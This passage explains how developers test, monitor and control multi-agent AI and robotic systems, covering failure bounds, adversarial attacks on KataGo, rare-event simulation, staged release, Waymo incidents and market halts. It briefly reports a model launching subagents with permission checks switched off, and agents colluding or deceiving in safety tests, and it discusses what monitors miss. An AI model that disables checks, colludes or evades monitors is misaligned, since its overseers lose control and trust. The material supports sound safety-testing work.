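Replaying the run can help show whether a fault lies in an agent, a link or the protocol. Suppose a reviewer approves a program with the wrong tax rate, although the researcher had found the right one. The developer restores the run to the point just before the approval and adds the correct rate to the reviewer's input. If the reviewer still approves the program, the fault is probably in that agent. If it now objects, the developer checks why the rate was missing from its input. A summary may have dropped the rate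 after the researcher sent it, which is a fault in the link, or the team's instructions may never have required anyone to send it, which is a fault in the protocol.

Testers need to repeat each replay, and run others with no change, because a failed run may succeed the second time without any repair, as many of the group bookings did.

A pairwise design also needs an extra step after a failure. Any of the ten pairs of models in a failed test could be responsible, and Lanus and colleagues warn that a covering array does not guarantee that testers can identify the cause. The developer can rerun the failed team five times, replacing the model in a different role each time. If the failure disappears only when the planner or the coder is replaced, that pair is probably the cause. If failures occur randomly, each of the five versions again needs several runs.

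Protocol faults can cause many of a team's failures. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a program in which a model first recruits a team by listing its members in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, format errors caused 53% of the failures on a general-knowledge test and 57% on a mathematics test. The team never produced an answer in those cases, so they don't measure how well it reasons. Either a better model or a more tolerant format could have fixed the problem, so a failure need not have a single cause.

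The strongest evidence for what caused a failure comes from changing the suspected cause and testing again. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. With the same underlying model, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4%, and an added check of the program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. Checking had the larger effect here even though design failures were more common in the dataset, so fixing the most common kind of failure does not always help most.

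The list is also incomplete. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failures of forecasting teams to MAST's entries. Two of them fitted. In one, the team's discussion suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, the team's later stages accepted weak evidence without checking it. The third, in which the agents drifted towards a middle estimate, matched no single entry.

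*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes interact. But it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same communication problems occur in successful runs. Researchers are still working on automatic ways to find the cause of a failure. *DCFA* (2026) proposes one, and describes understanding why and how teams go off course as a "critical research gap".

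### Multi-agent tests in system cards

AI companies publish few results from multi-agent tests. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards was the vending-machine market, Vending-Bench Arena. That count leaves out a test of multi-agent search in Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 5 card has two multi-agent capability tests, BrowseComp and the programming test ProgramBench. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, lists only ProgramBench in its multi-agent section.

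BrowseComp and ProgramBench measure how well and how fast a team works, and what it costs. Neither measures whether a team is less cautious than one agent, whether its members collude, or how they treat one another's users. The September card does mention a safety problem involving several agents. In very rare cases, Mythos 5.1 launched subagents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic found those cases by monitoring the model's use inside the company.

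## Searching for rare failures and estimating their frequency

Some failures are too rare to appear in a few dozen runs but common enough to matter once a system is in use. If a company's robots pass through doorways 100,000 times a day and collide once in every 10,000 passages, they will collide about ten times a day. To find such failures before release, developers can run a very large number of ordinary tests, train an opponent to cause failures, or simulate conditions that make them more frequent. For small systems, developers can sometimes prove that a failure cannot happen.

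### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a group fails in a share $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The probability that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the total number of runs, and the developer needs about 47,000 runs with no second failure to show the same limit.

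Each configuration needs its own 30,000 runs, because a new model or prompt can change the failure rate. The 16 teams in the pairwise design above would need 480,000 runs, and all 1,024 possible teams would need about 31 million.

The number of independent runs can also be much smaller than the total. Suppose a developer writes 300 test situations and runs each one 100 times. If the situation alone determines whether the group fails, the 30,000 runs provide only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so 3,000 runs of ten copies each are not 30,000 independent tests of the agent.

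Memories that carry over between runs cause a similar problem, since a thousand such runs may test only one history. Starting every run from a clean copy, in a newly drawn situation, makes the runs independent. Richard and colleagues add that random variation affects a single answer differently from a chain of steps in which each output becomes the next input.

### Training an adversary

The $3/n$ bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Another agent may be able to create conditions that almost never arise otherwise, and a developer can train one to look for them:

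1. Freeze the agent under test, called the victim, so that it stops learning.
2. Put a new agent, the adversary, in the same environment and reward it when the victim fails.
3. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning, against weaker versions of the victim at first if it would otherwise never succeed.
4. Run the trained adversary against the victim in new games and count the failures.

Freezing the victim keeps the adversary's learning problem from shifting, as when agents take turns learning. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league were trained for a similar purpose, but the main agents kept training to resist them.

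*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used this method against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could not read KataGo's internal parameters, but it could run KataGo's network to predict the program's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the patched program won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. By the $3/n$ rule, its loss rate against that adversary was below 0.3%, but this bound did not apply to other opponents. The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, again without search, and it won all 1,048 games.

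The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

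### Why KataGo's record did not reveal the weakness

People, including many professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The adversary makes dangerous rings appear in almost every game. A win rate, like the result of a component test, is an average over the situations that arise. If these rings appeared in one ordinary game in 100,000 and KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by only 0.001 percentage points.

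KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself, which were unlikely to steer a game towards such a ring. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, so testers who looked only for stronger opponents would not have chosen it. KataGo's own estimates also gave no warning, because it typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

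Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both very strong programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Defences against the ring attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new version. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games, even though KataGo was searching much further ahead.

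Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the usual type had trouble recognising large shapes. The table shows results with 65,536 search steps per move.

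| Defence | Games lost to an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. A new adversary won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round experiment when the program used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defences worked best against attacks the program had already encountered, and defending against a known attack took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

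Most successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to avoid, but a program trained against one could still lose to another. One adversary found a different weakness, making KataGo give away two stones because it failed to account for a rule against repeating positions.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports progress with a network that combines the old design with transformer layers. The original adversary succeeded in 70.4% of games against the comparison network and 23.9% against the new one. The stated margins of error, about 3 percentage points, would be right for 720 independent games, but the games used only 24 openings, each played 30 times. If the opening decided every result, the margin for the new network would be about 17 points. The improvement is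 large enough that it is probably still real. A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not train a new adversary against their network, which is the test that earlier defences failed.

KataGo gained a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. No published study appears to have trained an adversary against the new networks, so it is unclear whether they still have the weakness.

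### Finding more than one failure

Trained adversaries may become more useful, relative to random disturbances, as systems grow. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained an adversary to remove some of a victim's available actions in small games, including variants of a simple poker game. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a poker game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, but this trend comes from one family of games.

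A drawback of training an adversary is that once it finds one reliable way to make the group fail, it has little incentive to look for others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which instead searches directly for situations in which a group performs badly and is designed to collect varied ones.

Developers also need to check that the failures they find are distinct. The review *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) discusses a set of 52 failure scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that were irrelevant to how the tested car should drive. Counting all 52 would overstate the number of faults to fix.

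### Making crashes common and correcting the count

Finding a failure does not show how often it will happen. Ordinary driving simulations can estimate how often crashes happen, but they need an enormous number of runs because crashes are rare. Rare-event simulation makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then corrects the estimate to account for this.

Suppose another robot cuts in front of a delivery robot in 1 of every 1,000 journeys. In the test, the developer makes this happen in half of the runs. Each run then gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the test:

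| Type of run | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another robot cuts in | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 50 |
| Nobody cuts in | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by the number of runs, or $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0001$. That is 1 crash in 10,000 journeys, although 5% of the test runs ended in a crash. With 1,000 ordinary runs, the developer would have had about a 10% chance of seeing a crash.

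This estimate is much less certain for crashes in which nobody cuts in. The 500 runs without a cut-in produced no crashes, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of such crashes, 60 times the estimated total of 0.01%. A single crash in those runs would have raised the estimated total to 0.21%. Making one danger more common in testing therefore teaches a developer a lot about that danger but may reveal very little about others.

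Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which *Nature* published in 2023, applied this idea to traffic. They first built a model of ordinary driving from recorded human behaviour. They then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and with what probability. If $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the situation, the weight of a run is

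$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)},$$

where $P$ is the natural probability and $q$ the probability in the test. Changing many steps would make the weights extremely uneven, so that a few runs would dominate the estimate. The network therefore changes the behaviour of one vehicle at a few critical moments. At every other step, $P$ and $q$ are equal and the factor is 1.

Critical moments are also rare in the training data, which makes it hard for a network to learn from them. Feng and colleagues removed the steps with no danger of a crash and joined the remaining steps together. In their basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the steps.

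The simulated car in that test crashed about once every 6 million runs in natural traffic and once every 310 in the altered traffic. Estimating its natural crash rate to within 30% took about 190 million runs in natural traffic and 91,000 in altered traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. Crashes were 20,000 times as common in the altered traffic, but the number of runs needed fell by a smaller factor because some crashes had much larger weights than others. If all the weights had been equal, about 9,400 runs would have been enough.

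The method's reweighted crash rates agreed with those from 234 million simulations in natural traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. In a further test, a real car drove on two empty tracks while its software received simulated traffic. The method needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while testing in natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

Reweighting gives the right answer on average only if every natural situation that can lead to a crash still has some chance of occurring in the test. If the simulated vehicles never brake suddenly, reweighting cannot account for the crashes that sudden braking would cause. The estimate also depends on the model of natural traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) compares such a model with five years of crash records from Michigan. The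 simulated vehicles crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. These similar overall rates do not guarantee that the model has the right mix of crashes, or that people would behave around a driverless car as they do around human drivers.

### Recent successors

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine reweighted traffic with a fixed set of scenarios, similar to a human driving test. They cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testing only extreme situations could miss the causes of such crashes. An outside organisation can run both tests without access to the car's software, which matters because there is still no established independent testing programme for driverless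 cars.

Other recent methods try to make the dangerous situations more realistic. CrashSim, from *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches over the vehicles' whole paths and penalises those that differ too much from normal traffic. The paper argues that older rare-event methods often rely on simplified models that limit how the vehicles can interact. Realistic crashes help developers find faults, but developers can use them to estimate how often failures occur only if they also know how likely each crash was in natural traffic and in the test.

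Subset simulation, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also describes, splits a rare event into more common stages. If two robots come within a metre of each other in 1% of journeys, come within 20 centimetres in a tenth of those, and collide in a tenth of those, the collision rate is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$. The developer needs far fewer runs to estimate each of these fractions than to estimate the collision rate directly.

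These methods are harder to apply to teams of language models, because nobody knows the natural probability of every message a customer might send. Mirto and colleagues found that research on validating multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks, and they list generating adversarial sequences of events as a direction for future work. A developer can still reweight test runs for a simple fault whose frequency is known. If a team's search tool returns an outdated page in 1 of 5,000 runs, the developer can plant such a page in half of the test runs and give each run with a planted page a weight of 0.0004.

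### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement. For a small system, a program called a model checker can examine every state the system can reach. Suppose each of three robots is approaching the doorway, waiting, inside it or through it. Together they have $4^3 = 64$ possible states. If they all stop for one another, the checker finds a state in which all three are waiting and none has a permitted move. It also reports the steps that led there, which show the developer how the jam arises.

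The developer could then add a rule that the lowest-numbered waiting robot goes first, and run the checker again. If the checker finds no jammed state, the jam is impossible in the model however many times the robots meet, which no number of clean test runs can establish. But the proof covers only what the model includes. If the model assumes that a robot in the doorway always keeps moving, a real robot with a flat battery could still block the door.

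The exponential growth in states that makes training harder also limits model checking. Ten robots, each in one of the four conditions, have about a million possible combinations, even before the model includes positions, speeds or memories. Model checkers can often treat many states as a group, but this doesn't always avoid the growth. Neural network policies are even harder to check, because the checker has to compute what the network will do over whole ranges of sensor readings.

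Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the proof into smaller parts. In its simplest form, the developer proves two things about components $M_1$ and $M_2$:

- $M_1$ guarantees $G$, provided that its surroundings satisfy an assumption $A$.
- $M_2$ guarantees $A$.

The two together therefore guarantee $G$. In the doorway example, $M_2$ could be a controller that has a single electronic pass and reissues it only after getting it back. The developer proves $A$, that no two robots ever hold the pass at once. The robots are $M_1$, and the developer proves that each is in the doorway only while it holds the pass. Together, these proofs show that two robots are never in the doorway at once. Checking a robot involves only eight states, since it can be in any of four conditions with or without the pass, and one check is enough if all ten robots run the same program.

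This proof rules out collisions in the doorway but does not show that any robot gets through, since it would also hold for a controller that never issued the pass. A proof that the robots make progress must avoid circular assumptions. For example, "A will go if B goes" and "B will go if A goes" are both true of two robots that wait for each other forever.

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will always make good decisions, but a developer can sometimes verify the ordinary software around it. For example, a proof might show that a payment tool rejects every transfer without a reviewer's approval, whatever the other agents write, though the reviewer could still approve a bad transfer. Richard and colleagues conclude that developers could support some narrow claims about such systems, including claims about rules that software enforces while the system runs, if the methods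 mature.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it can support | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs with no failure | An upper bound on the failure rate | Independent runs under the conditions of normal use |
| Trained adversary | A found failure | Whether the adversary's actions are possible in use |
| Rare-event simulation | An estimated failure rate | Correct natural frequencies, and some chance of every kind of failure in the test |
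| Formal verification | A guarantee for every case in the model | A model that matches the real system |

An adversary that finds no failures is only weak evidence of safety. KataGo's defences also looked sound until someone trained a new adversary. Reporting how much computing power the search used and how much the adversary could see is more informative, because the developer then knows roughly how hard a failure is to find by that method.

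The choice also depends on who will interact with the agents. In a closed warehouse, how often a failure occurs naturally is a good guide to the damage it will cause. When agents deal with strangers who may want them to fail, even a rare failure can do a lot of damage, because someone who discovers it can cause it repeatedly. Before 2022, a ring attack on KataGo was extremely rare. Once the method was public, people used it to beat several of the strongest Go programs.

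## Releasing in stages and watching the running system

A system test gives evidence about one group of agents in one set of conditions, and both can change after release. A supplier may update a model, the number of users may double, or another company's robots may start using the same doorway. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that a group can also gain members without its owner noticing. For example, a company may control every agent in its customer-service system until some customers start sending their own agents. After any of these changes, the earlier evidence may no longer apply, so testing has to continue while the group is in use.

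### Starting with a few agents

A cautious release could go like this:

1. Release a few agents in one place with limited permissions. A programming team might propose changes to the code but not install them.
2. Write down beforehand what the group must achieve before it can expand, and what would make it shrink again.
3. Raise one limit at a time. If the number of agents and their permissions increase together and failures rise, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.
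4. Before each increase, run the next size in a sandbox, including a day when everything goes wrong at once.
5. Repeat the system tests whenever a member's model, prompt or tools change, and keep the old version ready to put back.

The conditions for expansion should be based on the number of meetings between agents, because robots can work for weeks without meeting. Three robots form 3 pairs, while thirty form 435. If every pair meets equally often, thirty robots have as many meetings in one day as three have in 145 days. A month without problems among three robots is therefore weak evidence about how thirty will behave on their first morning.

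Retesting a team after replacing one member takes many runs. In a team of five, a new member changes four of the ten pairs, so testing that member alone is not enough. If the replacement raises the team's failure rate from 2% to 4%, the developer needs about 1,200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few developers will do that for every update, so some changes of this size will first be noticed in use.

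California law requires companies to release driverless cars in stages. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test ordinary cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial use. By the $3/n$ rule, 50,000 miles without a particular failure puts its rate below about one in 17,000 miles. But a company could drive the required miles with a few cars that never meet each other on the road.

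### Hundreds of cars asking for help

Waymo's robotaxis had driven tens of millions of miles in California before a power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said the cars had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

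A simplified example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Ten remote workers who spend 30 seconds on each request can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive steadily at 15 a minute, nobody waits. At 25 a minute, the queue grows by five every minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach a worker.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days. The checks worked during smaller power cuts, but the company was revising them to suit the size of its fleet.

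*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 reports mentioned several cars. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another had blocked a fire crew's route at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

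Emergency dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a county agency's account of a later hearing, Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had slowed the hotline too. The hotline, which people needed to get stuck cars cleared, was therefore hardest to reach when the most cars were stuck.

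### One fault repeated in many cars

To tell an interaction effect from a repeated fault, an investigator can ask whether each car would have failed if it had been alone on the road. In the power cut, most of the waiting cars probably would not have, because a lone car would have received a prompt answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. He argues that this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. The cars' similarity also contributed, because they all ran the same software, which produced the same question at dark traffic lights all over the area.

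Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

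The three cars in one closure seem to have had the same fault, which each would have shown alone. But neither Waymo nor the DMV gave a technical cause in these statements, and one car may have influenced the next. The DMV also told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*) that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The corrective action did not keep the cars out of every closure.

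Another way to tell a fault in each car from an interaction effect is to plot incidents per car at each stage of a release. This often works, provided the roads and the weather stay similar. If each car has the same fault and acts separately, doubling the fleet roughly doubles the number of incidents, so the rate per car stays level. Interaction effects can grow much faster. In the example with ten remote workers, a two-thirds increase in requests raised the delay from zero to 15 minutes.

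The two problems also need different remedies. More remote workers would shorten the queue in a power cut but would not keep a car out of a construction zone it failed to recognise. Cutting the fleet helps with both problems but doesn't fix either. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Cruise, another robotaxi company, agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023 after its cars had blocked intersections and emergency crews. That October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, a kind of failure that can happen with only one car on the road.

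At the time of the Cruise agreement, the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. Since April 2026 it has also been able to restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or types of road. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting evidence that it has fixed the problem. The November order used this approach to bar Waymo from freeways while letting it keep driving on city streets.

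### Signals from the whole group

A monitor that watches agents one at a time can miss coordination between them, such as the unauthorised coordination in tests that OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. The institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for its tests, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

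Several measurements describe the group rather than its members:

| Signal | Problem it can reveal | What it can miss | How false alarms arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of actions | Copies making the same mistake | Agents that collude by doing different things | Everyone correctly picks the best option |
| Message volume | Overload, or agents stuck in a loop | Coordination through shared files or public prices | A busy day |
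| Contention for resources | Queues and jams | Capacity that nobody tries to use | Short bursts that clear by themselves |
| Idle members | Work that each agent leaves to the others | Agents that keep busy without helping | Agents with nothing to do |
| Price levels | Collusion between sellers | Sellers that divide up the customers, or prices that were high from the start | Rising costs |

What a monitor detects can depend on how its signal is defined. California's utilities regulator counts any stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 of these during the power cut, but the company says the total may include cars waiting in ordinary traffic, because only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. The DMV's new reports count only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of the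 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so at most about 64 would have met the DMV's definition. The regulator's measure produces false alarms, while the DMV's would leave out most of a jam like the one in December. However, the DMV's reports must state whether several cars from one company were stuck at the same time, which is a group-level signal.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It would presumably have gone off around 5 p.m. on the day of the power cut, 55 minutes before the company suspended rides. An alert based on the number of dark lights could have given up to five hours' more warning, but for most of the afternoon it would have looked like a false alarm, because the cars were mostly getting through the dark intersections without trouble.

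When problems are rare, even a good monitor's alarms are usually false. Suppose a monitor checks a group every hour, a real problem occurs in 10 of 10,000 hours, and the monitor catches nine of them. If it also goes off in 1% of normal hours, it produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. Requiring two signals at once would remove many false alarms, but also some real ones. A developer can also let an alarm trigger a less disruptive response, such as a closer look or a pause in expansion, and reserve a full stop for stronger evidence.

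A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents can share their weaknesses. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family, which he says is currently unusual.

### The flash crash and automatic halts

Stock markets have the longest experience of stopping automated agents that react to one another. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and the SEC) completed that September, describes how this happened.

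A trading firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

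The Chicago exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in that contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The pause probably helped, given the timing, but nobody can rerun the day without it to check. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

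The pause covered only one contract, and the trouble had already spread to other shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 of them went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the safeguards that followed: pauses for single shares from June 2010, and a system approved in 2012 that blocks trades after a large, sudden price move.

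Halting one part of a system can also lead to halts in other parts. On 24 August 2015, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the start of trading in many shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes how funds that held those shares kept trading, and their prices fell rapidly without the shares' prices as a guide. These falls set off further halts, and The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports a total of 1,278 halts in 327 funds and similar products. A developer who plans to halt one part of a group therefore has to test what the other parts do while it is stopped.

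A market is also unusually easy to stop, since delaying an order by five seconds rarely hurts anyone. A self-driving car is harder to stop, because stopping in an intersection is itself a failure. Reports from San Francisco peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the cars still had to get off the streets. Language-model agents can have the same difficulty if they are halted halfway through changing a database. Each agent needs a state in which it can safely stop, and the developer should rehearse bringing the whole group to a safe stop at once.

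### Controls and the evidence for them

Who can apply a control depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and each controls only its own agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Halting all the agents takes one command in the first tier, requires the organisations to agree in the second, and may be impossible in the third.

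The framework also separates controls by when they act. Preventive controls make a failure less likely, recovery controls limit the damage, and assurance controls check that the others work. All of these rely on foundational controls, such as identity records and shared logs. Reid and colleagues present the controls as options rather than requirements, since the right choice depends on how much harm a failure could do.

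| Control | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Keep demand below capacity | Recommended on the basis of queueing arithmetic |
| Identity records | Show which agent did what, and for whom | Recommended as a basis for other controls |
| Varied models | Stop agents from making the same mistake | Partly tested |
| Automatic halts | Stop a failure from feeding on itself | Used in real markets, with mixed results |
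| Named person responsible | Make somebody answerable for each agent | Recommended by analogy with human organisations |

A rate limit has to cover the group as well as each agent. If each of 829 cars may ask one question a minute, the group can still send 829 a minute. Limiting requests for help also does not protect a waiting car unless it has a safe place to wait.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mixed teams can also lack shared conventions, as in the light-switch game. Ezaki and colleagues spread out some models' choices without mixing models, by adding random numbers to the prompts.

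Identity records help only if they outlast the agents, which may exist for only a few minutes. Each record needs to link an agent to its owner, its model version and the agent that created it. Otherwise, an investigator may know that an agent sent a harmful instruction but not who owned it.

Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who is responsible for its actions and for the limits on them. In the closest experiment, a safety lead and a shared specification made teams more careful, but that lead was another agent. The high-frequency traders passed their contracts around in 14 seconds, which is too fast for a person to react, so the first halt has to be automatic. The responsible person must then decide whether the group can restart, and must be reachable when others need the agents moved. During the power cut in San Francisco, dispatchers spent so long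 on hold that the mayor contacted Waymo directly. SFMTA reports that the mayor also had to do this during an emergency earlier that year, in June.
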